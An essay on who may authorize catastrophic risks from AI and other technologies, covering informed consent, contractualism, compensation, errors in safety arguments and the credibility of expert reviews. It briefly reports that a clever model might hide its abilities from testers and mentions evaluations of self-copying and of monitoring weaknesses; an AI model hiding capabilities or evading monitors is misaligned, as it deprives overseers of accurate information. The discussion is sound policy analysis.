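The code of practice explains how a company can meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and not to proceed if a model exceeds that level. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. These commitments are closer to a risk acceptance criterion than anything in American law, but each company chooses its own criterion. Just Security criticizes the Act and the guidance for not specifying how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction.

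The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his company's use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with much the same access as employees. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. Because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor who thinks a model is too dangerous can tell the company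 but has no legal power to stop its release.

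## Can the people exposed to the risk consent to it?

Medicine has the clearest rule about who may accept a risk. Before an operation, the surgeon explains what she will do, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are, and the patient agrees or refuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this rule came to dominate clinical practice during the twentieth century and replaced the belief that "doctor knows best". The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". According to an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry, informed consent gives a single non-expert a veto.

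People who understood a risk and could have refused it can hardly complain later that somebody else decided for them. Consent of this kind also works outside hospitals, at least in small groups. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge with you and two relatives in the back. The driver asks whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. You say no, and the driver waits. Häggström compares this driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He writes that Altman had asked very few, or perhaps none, of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives.

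### Eight thousand refusals

Suppose somebody did ask all of them, and only one person in a million refused.

8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000 refusals

Under the medical rule, any one of those 8,000 people could stop the project. Some would have misunderstood the question and others might object to everything, but their refusals would still count, because a patient doesn't need a good reason to refuse surgery.

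Requiring consent from everyone affected creates a dilemma, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described in 2006 and Häggström applies to AI. If everyone affected has a veto, projects that affect many people cannot go ahead, and the technological progress that made the world richer would stop. If other people can override a refusal, the procedure may still be fair, but Hansson thinks it should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

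Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, thinks it is practically impossible to get consent from everyone a change to the climate would affect. Asking them all would be hard but conceivable. At ten minutes each, it would take about 1.3 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for some 670,000 people, and India alone used more than two million officials for its 2011 census. The main difficulty is deciding what to do when the answers differ, because a project that endangers a shared atmosphere can't be limited to the people who consent.

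A veto can also harm other people, which was the argument against delaying Harvard's balloon flight. If those people could veto inaction in turn, neither acting nor refraining would be permissible. One answer is that requiring consent protects people only from what others do to them. That is convincing for a particle collider, because cancelling it endangers nobody, but less so for the climate, because other people's emissions cause the warming.

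Many people could not give informed consent even if asked, including the children under 15 who make up about a quarter of the world's population. Adults would have to judge risks that experts can't measure, but this alone doesn't make consent impossible. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug accept dangers that nobody fully understands, and their consent is valid if the doctors admit how little they know.

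Jukka Varelius, another philosopher, defends a collective form of informed consent. He thinks a veto suits some group decisions, and that in the others each person's say should depend on how much she has at stake. A family whose house a reservoir would flood would have more say than a distant household that would get slightly cheaper electricity. This is sensible for reservoirs, and perhaps for solar geoengineering, which could affect some countries much more than others. But it gives little guidance about a risk of extinction, because everyone's life is at stake. Either everyone gets a veto, which brings back the 8,000 refusals, or everyone gets an equal say, which amounts to a vote.

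Wong points out that consent need not be explicit. People might imply it by what they do, or there might be good reason to think they would agree if asked. He thinks many writers on geoengineering demand explicit consent because they favour a democracy in which citizens take part directly, and that someone who prefers government by representatives may be satisfied with less. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a rule for geoengineering research in 2009, but by 2013 they had given it up in favour of decisions by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected. A weaker form of consent is useful here only if it provides some answer to a person who objects that nobody asked them.

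### What people would have agreed to

Surgeons operate on an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death because she would almost certainly agree if she could speak. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. It is attractive for global risks because it doesn't require asking eight billion people.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Enoch (2018), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that the usual objections to hypothetical consent fail, at least in some cases. He distinguishes two concerns about autonomy: sovereignty, or having the last word over one's own life, and non-alienation, or living by values that one recognizes as one's own. An operation on an unconscious woman can fit her values even though she had no say in it. But a dispute about who may decide is mostly about sovereignty,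 and correctly guessing people's wishes doesn't give them the last word. A son who sells his mother's house while she is in hospital has no right to sell it, even though she might well have accepted the price.

The surgeons also had an excuse, since the woman couldn't answer and waiting would have killed her. The public is awake.

Wong adds that the answer depends on the conditions one imagines. Some philosophers imagine perfectly rational people in an ideal world, while others keep the inequalities of the real one. Whoever describes the conditions therefore has a large influence on the result. If a decision is legitimate because the imagined procedure is fair, the appeal to consent adds nothing.

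Even well-informed people disagree about how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would tolerate in exchange for advanced AI, and Häggström reports that Aaronson's own is 2 per cent. The limit that Adrian Kent derived for colliders, one in a million billion per year, is roughly twenty trillion times stricter. Nobody knows where between these two figures the hypothetical public would settle.

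Accepting 2 per cent once is also different from accepting it repeatedly, as Häggström warns. If every new model carried that risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases:

1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.51

### Whether anyone could reasonably reject the risk

Contractualism is a moral theory that keeps something of the individual veto but limits it to reasonable objections. In its best-known version, from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every set of principles that allows it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so a million small conveniences don't together outweigh one person's death.

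Risk makes this harder, because a person's objection can look different before and after the event. Suppose a city of a million people builds a railway that saves each resident an hour a week and gives each a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident every year. The railway is worth the risk for everyone if we judge it by each person's prospects beforehand, which philosophers call the ex ante view. But about one resident a year will die so that others can get home sooner. If we judge the railway by how things turn out, the ex post view, she has a much stronger objection to it than any resident would have to a slower journey.

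Judging by outcomes seems to forbid too much, including railways, driving and most building work, while judging by prospects permits too much. If the railway could run only if the city killed one resident a year, chosen by lot, everyone's prospects would be just as good, yet hardly anyone would think the killing acceptable.

The difficulty gets worse when a single event might kill everyone. Two projects could each give all eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death. In one, the deaths are independent, like road accidents, while in the other either everyone survives or everyone dies.

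| Project | Each person's chance of death | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents | 1 in a million | Almost certain | 8,000 |
| One event that kills everyone | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |

On the ex ante view, the two projects are equally acceptable because each person's prospects are the same. The ex post view may even favour the gamble with extinction if objections are weighed by the chance that anyone will end up with them, because the accidents will almost certainly have victims and the gamble almost certainly won't. That ranking seems backwards to anyone who agrees with Kent that risking everyone's life is at least as bad as causing the same expected number of deaths for certain.

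Contractualism is more helpful for comparing people whose prospects differ. A man with terminal cancer might gladly run a risk if faster AI research could find him a cure, whereas a healthy ten-year-old gains much less from faster research. If she has seventy years ahead of her, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction shortens her life by an average of 37 minutes, and it would be hard for her to insist that he give up his hope of a cure to prevent that. A 10 per cent chance shortens her life by an average of seven years, which she could reasonably reject however many people would benefit. So the probability of extinction matters a great deal even to a theory about what people owe each other, and nobody knows what that probability is for AI.

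### Trading risks with each other

Hansson's own test doesn't require each person's consent. It accepts a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of each person exposed. The test suits driving, where people endanger each other and nearly all of them benefit. Because it applies to each person separately, large gains for the many cannot make up for a bad deal for the few. The unwarned residents of New Mexico would have had a strong complaint under this test, because they were exposed to the fallout and got no comparable benefit.

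Global risks don't balance out in this way. Almost everyone can drive, but very few people can build a collider or a frontier AI model, so most of the world is exposed to the risk without being able to impose a similar one. Nor would it help to give more people the same privilege. Suppose a thousand laboratories could each run one experiment a year with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the human species. Together they would create a risk of about one in a thousand per year, and over a century it would build up:

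1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.095

That is almost a 10 per cent chance of extinction from permissions whose individual risks each looked tiny. A fair system would therefore have to ration the total risk, and somebody would have to decide who got a share and whether the exchange really benefited everyone. A company may sincerely promise that AI will eventually make everybody rich, but a person in Niger who is exposed to the risk now has no way to hold the company to that promise.

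### Paying people for the risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they paid for any harm, but he saw problems with this. People would still fear some harms even if they knew they would be compensated. And full compensation leaves the victim only as well off as before, so the person who imposed the risk keeps all the gain from a bargain the victim never had a chance to negotiate.

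Payment afterwards is no use if nobody survives. The obvious repair is to pay everyone beforehand for the risk itself. American agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at roughly $10 million for each death prevented, which gives a price for a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone:

$10,000,000 × 0.000001 = $10 per person

$10 × 8,000,000,000 = $80 billion

A very large company might be able to afford that. But the $10 million comes largely from studies of people who accept slightly more dangerous jobs for higher pay and who expect their children and their country to outlive them, and it was never meant to price the end of humanity. Such values also rise with income, so a company that paid local rates would pay the world's poorest people the least for endangering them. And a person who received ten dollars in the post from a laboratory she had never heard of would be exposed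 to the risk even if she didn't want to accept it for money.

### Whether using a chatbot counts as agreeing

John Locke held that even a traveller on the highway tacitly consents to the laws of the country. David Hume replied that, by that reasoning, a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, though he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

Some people make a similar claim about AI. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and they say this enthusiasm proves the public has agreed to what AI companies are doing. The Vox reporter Sigal Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1*, thinks this is very misleading, because much of the public doesn't know the costs and benefits of these systems and many people use technology only because they would be at a disadvantage without it. She says she wouldn't be on X if her job didn't seem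 to require it. A social media coordinator named Williams, who opposed AI on environmental grounds, told Dazed that her employer never formally required her to use ChatGPT but gave her so much work that she could hardly keep up without it.

Samuel's most important point is that agreeing to use a product is different from agreeing to the project behind it. A customer who wants help with a grocery list hasn't endorsed an attempt to build a machine that outperforms humans at general reasoning, which polls suggest most Americans do not want. Meg Leta Jones, a professor quoted by Dazed, says consent has to be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable". Using a chatbot is not specific consent to a risk of catastrophe, and it is not revocable either, because a customer who cancels her subscription is still just as exposed to the risk.

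The choice to buy a product or not may be all the consent anybody needs when the product endangers only its buyers, but it isn't enough when the risk also falls on billions of people who have never bought it. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted chatbots, but companies rarely hold a vote before they sell something, and customers can refuse by not buying it. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, pushes back on the increasingly popular complaint that AI isn't happening "in a democratic way", although he sometimes agrees with it.

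Wong discusses another way to infer consent, based on the risks people already accept. On this view, people who tolerate one technology have implicitly agreed to others that are no more dangerous. The engineer Chauncey Starr pioneered this approach in 1969, but his results make it hard to apply here. He found that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when somebody else imposes them. Wong adds that the method needs a common measure of risk, which nobody has when the probabilities are unknown, and that it lets experts speak for the public without consulting it.

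### People not yet born

Nobody can get explicit consent from people who don't exist yet. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) considers whether the actual or presumed consent of future generations could justify genetic changes that children would inherit. He thinks the debate is confused, and that the principle of informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict such changes. If he is right, the missing consent of future people is not a special objection to a global risk, but the people who take the risk also can't claim that their descendants would have agreed to it.

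Contractualism has trouble here as well. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born never exist, so none of them can reject anything. If humanity survives in a ruined world, most people alive after a few generations would owe their existence to the disaster, because large events change who meets whom, and so which children are born. Derek Parfit made this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If these people's lives were worth living, they could not say that the disaster had left them worse off. Few philosophers conclude that it would therefore be harmless. It is more plausible that some acts are wrong even when no particular person has a complaint, but then something other than a lack of consent must make them wrong.

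The way the law treats children suggests a more practical approach. Parents can agree to surgery for a small child, but only for the child's good. American rules generally let them enrol a child in medical research that offers the child no benefit only if the risk is minimal or slightly greater. A trustee for future generations could similarly accept a danger to them for their own sake, but not for the convenience or profit of people alive now. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but has no veto. The weakness of this approach is that people alive today choose the trustee.

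### What is owed to people who cannot refuse

Wong quotes the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering, under which researchers should, wherever possible, "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" the people affected. Researchers can almost always notify people, even if they can't get consent from everyone.

Besides refusing the risk, people who learn of a danger from AI can protest, support a campaign or decline to work for the company responsible. What they learn is useful only if it includes what the people creating the risk would rather leave out, such as a reviewer's dissent or a gap in the evidence.

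Consultation is worth little if it comes after the plan is fixed. Hansson's deepest objection to informed consent is that it gives the public a finished proposal to accept or reject, when people should help work out the alternatives. The Saami Council refused to discuss adjustments to a balloon flight for a similar reason. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "collective consent assemblies" for decisions about personal data, partly because users' data is often interlinked, so one person's click can affect someone who never clicked. Global risks have the same feature in an extreme form. An assembly that met early enough could at least change what a laboratory did, but it could not consent on behalf of a person who disagreed.

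People can still give ordinary consent in many smaller matters. A company can ask its customers before using their data, and an employer can ask its staff before giving them an AI tool. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* urges institutions to preserve meaningful consent to the use of AI wherever they can. People's inability to opt out of a global risk does not justify taking away the choices they can still make.

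The people exposed should also get a share of any benefits the risk makes possible. Hansson's fair exchange and Nozick's worry about one-sided bargains both support this. If a company endangers everyone to build an AI model, and the model helps to find a cure, the company has a duty to help the cure reach people who could never have afforded a subscription to the model. Someone who would have refused the risk still has a complaint after receiving a share, but a smaller one than if they had received nothing.

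## What expert review can and cannot authorize

When nobody can get consent from everyone at risk, institutions usually turn to experts. Brookhaven, CERN and the American health department all relied on a panel's findings when they let disputed work go ahead. Such findings can easily blur the difference between how large a risk is and whether anyone may take it.

Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority from practical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, whereas a directive from a practical authority is a reason to do something. A finding that a collider has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth is like the diagnosis. Two people can both believe it and disagree about switching the machine on without either making a mistake in physics, so a physicist who calls the chance acceptable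 is not reporting a result in physics.

### Raz and Estlund on experts and bosses

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of how knowledge might support authority. He argued that people normally come under an authority if they are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by working things out for themselves. For example, every driver has a reason to avoid head-on collisions, but many would occur if each driver chose a side of the road. A legislator who picks one side helps them all do what they already had reason to do. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz acknowledges that many readers found the account implausible and defends a modified version.

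*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) sets out two further conditions. Acting correctly on the matter in question must be more important than deciding for oneself, and people must be able to know that the authority knows better than they do.

Raz's theory applies well to a laboratory director. She already has an overwhelming reason not to cause a global catastrophe, but her hopes for the experiment make her a poor judge of whether it could cause one. She would probably follow that reason better if she treated an independent panel's refusal as final. The theory therefore supports giving reviewers a veto over the people who create the risk, which is more power than the collider panels had or than METR has over Anthropic.

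The theory does much less to show that a panel's approval binds everyone else, because the panel tells the public what to believe, not what to do. Deciding for oneself may also matter a good deal when one's life is in danger, which is why patients can refuse sound medical advice. Although no individual can decide alone whether to accept a global risk, people can decide together, and leaving the decision to experts takes that away from them.

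Raz himself thought that authority required more than knowing best. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gave him the example of a financial expert whose pension advice a client would do well to follow, but who has no right to give the client orders. Raz agreed, according to McBride, and explained that once the client believes the advice, the expert no longer knows better than the client what to do. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, quotes Raz's further concession that expertise matters to practical authority only when something else is present, such as a need for coordination. Drivers need somebody to choose which side of the road to use, but a collider panel does not meet a need of that kind.

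Some panels also fail the condition that people can know who knows better. The American health department did not name the reviewers who approved new H5N1 experiments in 2018, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers deserved deference.

The political philosopher David Estlund (2007) is more sceptical of experts. In *Democratic Authority*, he calls the step from knowing best to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and that most people never consented to their government. He proposes that a claim to rule must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Objections from people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule, don't count, but an objection can count even if it is mistaken.

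A safety panel would struggle to pass this test. Someone who distrusts a group of collider physicists because they all want to see the results is neither crazy nor vicious, even if the physicists are right. On Estlund's view, such doubts can stop the panel's knowledge from giving it authority.

Estlund argues that if fairness were all that mattered, a government could toss coins instead of holding elections. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because the evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make it more likely to be right. The economist Bryan Caplan, who debated Estlund online, objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". That is a fair objection to bare majority rule, which Estlund does not defend.

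In a procedure like that, experts give evidence but don't make the decision, though a body that ignored them would lose some of its claim to decide. Peter gives expertise a larger role. She thinks it can sometimes support authority, but warns that in politics it is often not enough. Where experts have good grounds to disagree, she argues, authority has to rest on people's accountability to one another. Expertise was clearly not enough when two estimates of the pandemic risk from altered flu viruses differed by a factor of millions.

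### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a unanimous panel may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. A full estimate also has to include the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability of disaster is:

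P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so you allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, you think disaster is still unlikely, with a chance of one in a thousand.

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 8 to 8,000. Nearly all of the increase comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

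The correction hardly affects an estimate of 10 per cent. It matters for tiny probabilities such as one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. Biomedical journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though they know that a mistake can be fatal. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

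A risk calculation can have correct arithmetic and still be wrong because its model leaves something out. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15, because they had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would add almost nothing to the explosion. Its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. According to Johnson's *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), the same assumption led to another test, Castle Romeo, yielding three times the predicted amount. The designers worked at Los Alamos, where physicists had completed the report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere eight years earlier.

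In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument that particle colliders were safe. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence than other physicists had supposed, because even if high-energy collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had survived. Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years by then. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the problem and calculated that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, a stricter bound than the main one from Dar and colleagues, so the correction gave no new reason to fear the collider.

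Error rates from other fields therefore need to be used carefully. Johnson uses them to suggest a chance of roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that CERN's safety assessment is wrong. That is probably too high for mistakes that would change the conclusion, since a rounding error in a medical paper usually doesn't change its finding. But Ord and colleagues add that many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of such mistakes could be higher than the retraction rate.

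### What to do with guesses

The numbers that go into the correction are largely guesses. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if a safety argument failed. The answer depends heavily on that number. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand:

| Assumed chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
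|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

The highest result is 50,000 times the lowest, so nobody can use the formula alone to work out how dangerous an experiment is. The formula does show that a reported risk of one in a billion deserves little weight until somebody has considered what would happen if the report were wrong.

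*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA launched *Challenger* in 1986 despite warnings from a contractor's engineers, and it broke up soon afterwards. Like people assessing AI risk, those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. People must rely on rough and disputed judgements when they have to choose and doing nothing is one of the choices. That seems right, but it makes the question of authority more pressing, because if a guess decides whether an experiment goes ahead, whoever picks the guess has more or less made the decision.

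Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and holding on to it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for a virus that might spread between people, because everyone knows how it would do harm. Strangelets are a harder case, because physicists can describe how one would do harm but have strong theoretical reasons to think that no collider could make a dangerous one.

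A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk of error. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the overall risk falls back to about 2 in a billion. CERN's 2008 case on black holes worked this way. It included evidence from dense stars in case the theory that black holes evaporate proved wrong. But arguments that share a theory or an author can fail together, as safeguards in a virus laboratory can.

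### Experts who want the experiment to go ahead

No argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong, so someone else has to judge how far to trust it. In a new field, most people who know enough to judge want the work to proceed.

Johnson writes that about half of the world's particle physicists are involved in research at CERN, and that the others are largely their friends and acquaintances. Few if any of them publicly objected to CERN's 2008 safety review, but in such a close community their silence is weaker evidence that the review was sound than it would be among strangers. John Ellis, who co-wrote the review, told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", though he thought people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that its arguments were valid. He may have meant only that the evidence was overwhelming,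 but reviewers who are sure of the answer before they start are less likely to find a mistake.

CERN also had an interest in how people talked about the risk. Its chief science officer told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had been instructed to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small.

Experts may accept more risk than other people because they gain more from taking it. A physicist who has waited a whole career for a collider benefits from it much more than a farmer does. Johnson contrasts the 1 in 10,000 bound that Brookhaven's panel called comfortable with the standard for announcing a new particle. Physicists wait until chance alone would produce such strong data less than about once in 3.5 million times. He thinks the panel's remark shows how much risk its members would tolerate. Kent more charitably guesses that they misunderstood their own figure, and he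 is probably right. Either way, physicists had a much clearer standard for avoiding a false discovery than for avoiding a catastrophe.

Critics can be biased too. Ord and colleagues note that a protester who expects danger may build a model that predicts it, just as an advocate may build one that predicts safety. AI is a partial exception to the general pattern, because some of the people who know the most powerful AI systems best are among the most worried about them. But they work for the companies that build those systems, where executives make the final decisions.

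### What makes a review credible

Johnson suggests that people who can't follow the physics can still learn something about a review's reliability from how complicated its safety argument is, since every extra assumption leaves room for bias. The main argument of Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk being assessed.

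Another of Johnson's tests is to compare what experts say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from black holes at CERN negligible. But writing about the financial crisis, she argued that even unlikely events need attention if they could do enough harm, and that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest.

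The most familiar remedy for weaknesses in the review itself is to bring in outsiders with no stake in the experiment. The collider debate suggests that neighbouring fields can supply some. Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, spotted the Brookhaven panel's misjudgements about risk, and a philosopher and a physicist from outside the laboratory found the gap in the argument from the Earth's survival. Complete independence is harder to find, since even Kent thanks CERN for financial support in his paper. Before Trinity, the only known checks on the ignition question came from inside the project. The man who recruited the Bevalac committee also sat on it. METR was external to Anthropic, but the company could have vetoed its report.

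The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed having two teams assess the danger. A blue team would try to be objective, a red team would try to show that the danger was real, and each would criticize the other's work over several rounds. Ord and colleagues think that methods like this could often make errors many times less likely, though they don't cite any measurements of the effect.

Nobody organized such a contest in any of the earlier cases. In 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that black holes made at CERN might be dangerous after all. Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points shortly before the collider was due to start, and Johnson says the exchange with CERN ended there. Fouchier and his critics argued about pandemic risk in a journal. Nobody in either dispute was responsible for keeping the two sides at work until they had found out exactly why they disagreed.

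Reviewers also need a limit fixed beforehand, so that nobody can adjust the standard to suit the result. Compton's limit of three in a million became public fourteen years after Trinity. Brookhaven's panel, the health department's 2017 framework and Anthropic's current policy all lack a numerical limit. Scientists can check whether an experiment meets a limit, but their training gives them no special claim to choose it. A limit set early also offers little protection if the people creating the risk set it. Oppenheimer's radiation threshold for evacuating people living near Trinity was at least twelve times the dose that the project's safety plan advised its own staff not to exceed.

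Publication lets strangers look for mistakes, which is how Kent corrected Brookhaven's. The Bevalac committee's single page vanished from the laboratory's records. The Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere was freely available online for a time, but by 2003 the government had closed access again, which Kent assumed was because of security fears after the attacks of September 2001. Some details of pathogens and AI models are too dangerous to print, but a reviewer with full access can still publish the conclusion, the doubts and a general account of what is missing. METR did something like this when it disclosed that examples Anthropic had withheld made the company's monitoring look weaker.

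A finding of safety covers only the activity the reviewers examined, and it depends on what they knew at the time. In 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that CERN's collider might make one. CERN's next review, in 2003, relied on the theory that black holes evaporate, but then a respected physicist questioned the theory and CERN had to make a new case for safety. Johnson thinks this history could be evidence that CERN was working towards a predetermined answer, but honest correction would look the same. CERN did better here than Brookhaven, which, as far as Kent knew, never sought new authorization after its panel revised its report.

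AI models change much faster than colliders do. Anthropic released new models less than a month after METR published its October review of the company's risk report, so any permission based on that review would have needed renewing almost at once.

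## Can large benefits or a dangerous rival replace permission?

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting the Earth. A private company owns the only rocket that could push it aside, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attempt will cause a collision. The launch window closes tonight, and no government can be reached. Hardly anyone would want the company to hold back because it lacked a mandate. Waiting would expose everyone to a risk a hundred times greater, which nobody consented to either.

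AI developers and their defenders claim that AI could do so much good that delay would itself be a disaster. They also claim that a less careful rival will build it anyway. If either claim is true, a company that waits for permission might do more harm than one that goes ahead.

The asteroid case is persuasive partly because the launch reduces a danger that people already face, everybody accepts the numbers, there is no time to ask permission, and the emergency will be over by morning.

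### What a 2 per cent risk would buy

Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is the best-known attempt to put a number on how much risk the benefits of AI could be worth. He proposed it in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He defined it more narrowly than Häggström does, as the risk of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

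0.02 × 8,000,000,000 = 160,000,000 expected deaths

His main reason was curiosity. He thought a model clever enough to be frightening would also be clever enough to prove deep theorems or explain what came before the Big Bang. He also hoped AI might help with climate change and war. He warned that refusing a technology can do great harm. The campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world, but in his view they forced the world to burn more fossil fuel. When people asked who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, he replied that one could ask the same about the printing press, electricity and cars.

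The nuclear example shows that caution can kill people. It is less helpful on who should decide, because governments licensed the reactors. The comparison with the printing press fails because Aaronson's own figure is a 1 in 50 chance of human extinction, and no printer thought books carried that risk.

Some readers took the 2 per cent for a forecast. The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had only stated the risk he would tolerate. He then forecast a probability of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

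On Aaronson's figures, the case for going ahead depends on the difference between two guesses of about the same size. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, thinks a decision like this needs a much wider margin. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he suggests that benefits 1.1 times the costs would not justify a serious risk to others, while benefits ten times the costs might, if the people deciding were confident that they hadn't made a tenfold error.

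Aaronson has since become much more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of that name, he wrote that governments needed to be more cautious about AI. By September 2026, he thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, had been right all along about the greatest challenge facing civilization (Aaronson (2026), *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*).

### Who has to prove what

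Olle Häggström uses the example of a taxi driver who asks his passengers before jumping a drawbridge to save five minutes, to show how poorly the benefit justifies the risk. He grants that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but the possible loss is also far greater and nobody knows the odds. He concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver.

That conclusion depends on how large the benefits are for each person. Someone with forty years left to live who accepts a 1 per cent chance of death gives up 0.4 years on average, or nearly five months. For most people, a better chatbot isn't worth five months of life, but a cure for cancer might be worth that to many people, so a benefit could in principle be large enough to be worth the risk.

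Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and accepts that others will disagree. His more important point is that developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. He thinks their tests can't show this, because no finite set of tests covers everything a model will meet in use, a clever enough model might hide its abilities, and staff have to start using a model in order to test it. OpenAI released GPT-4 even though, as he notes, its own report said the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and called for more research.

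Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show a government agency that a new drug is safe before selling it. Anthropic accepts part of this burden, since each of its Risk Reports must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. But Anthropic's own executives, rather than a government agency, decide whether the explanation is good enough, so the burden does little to restrain the company.

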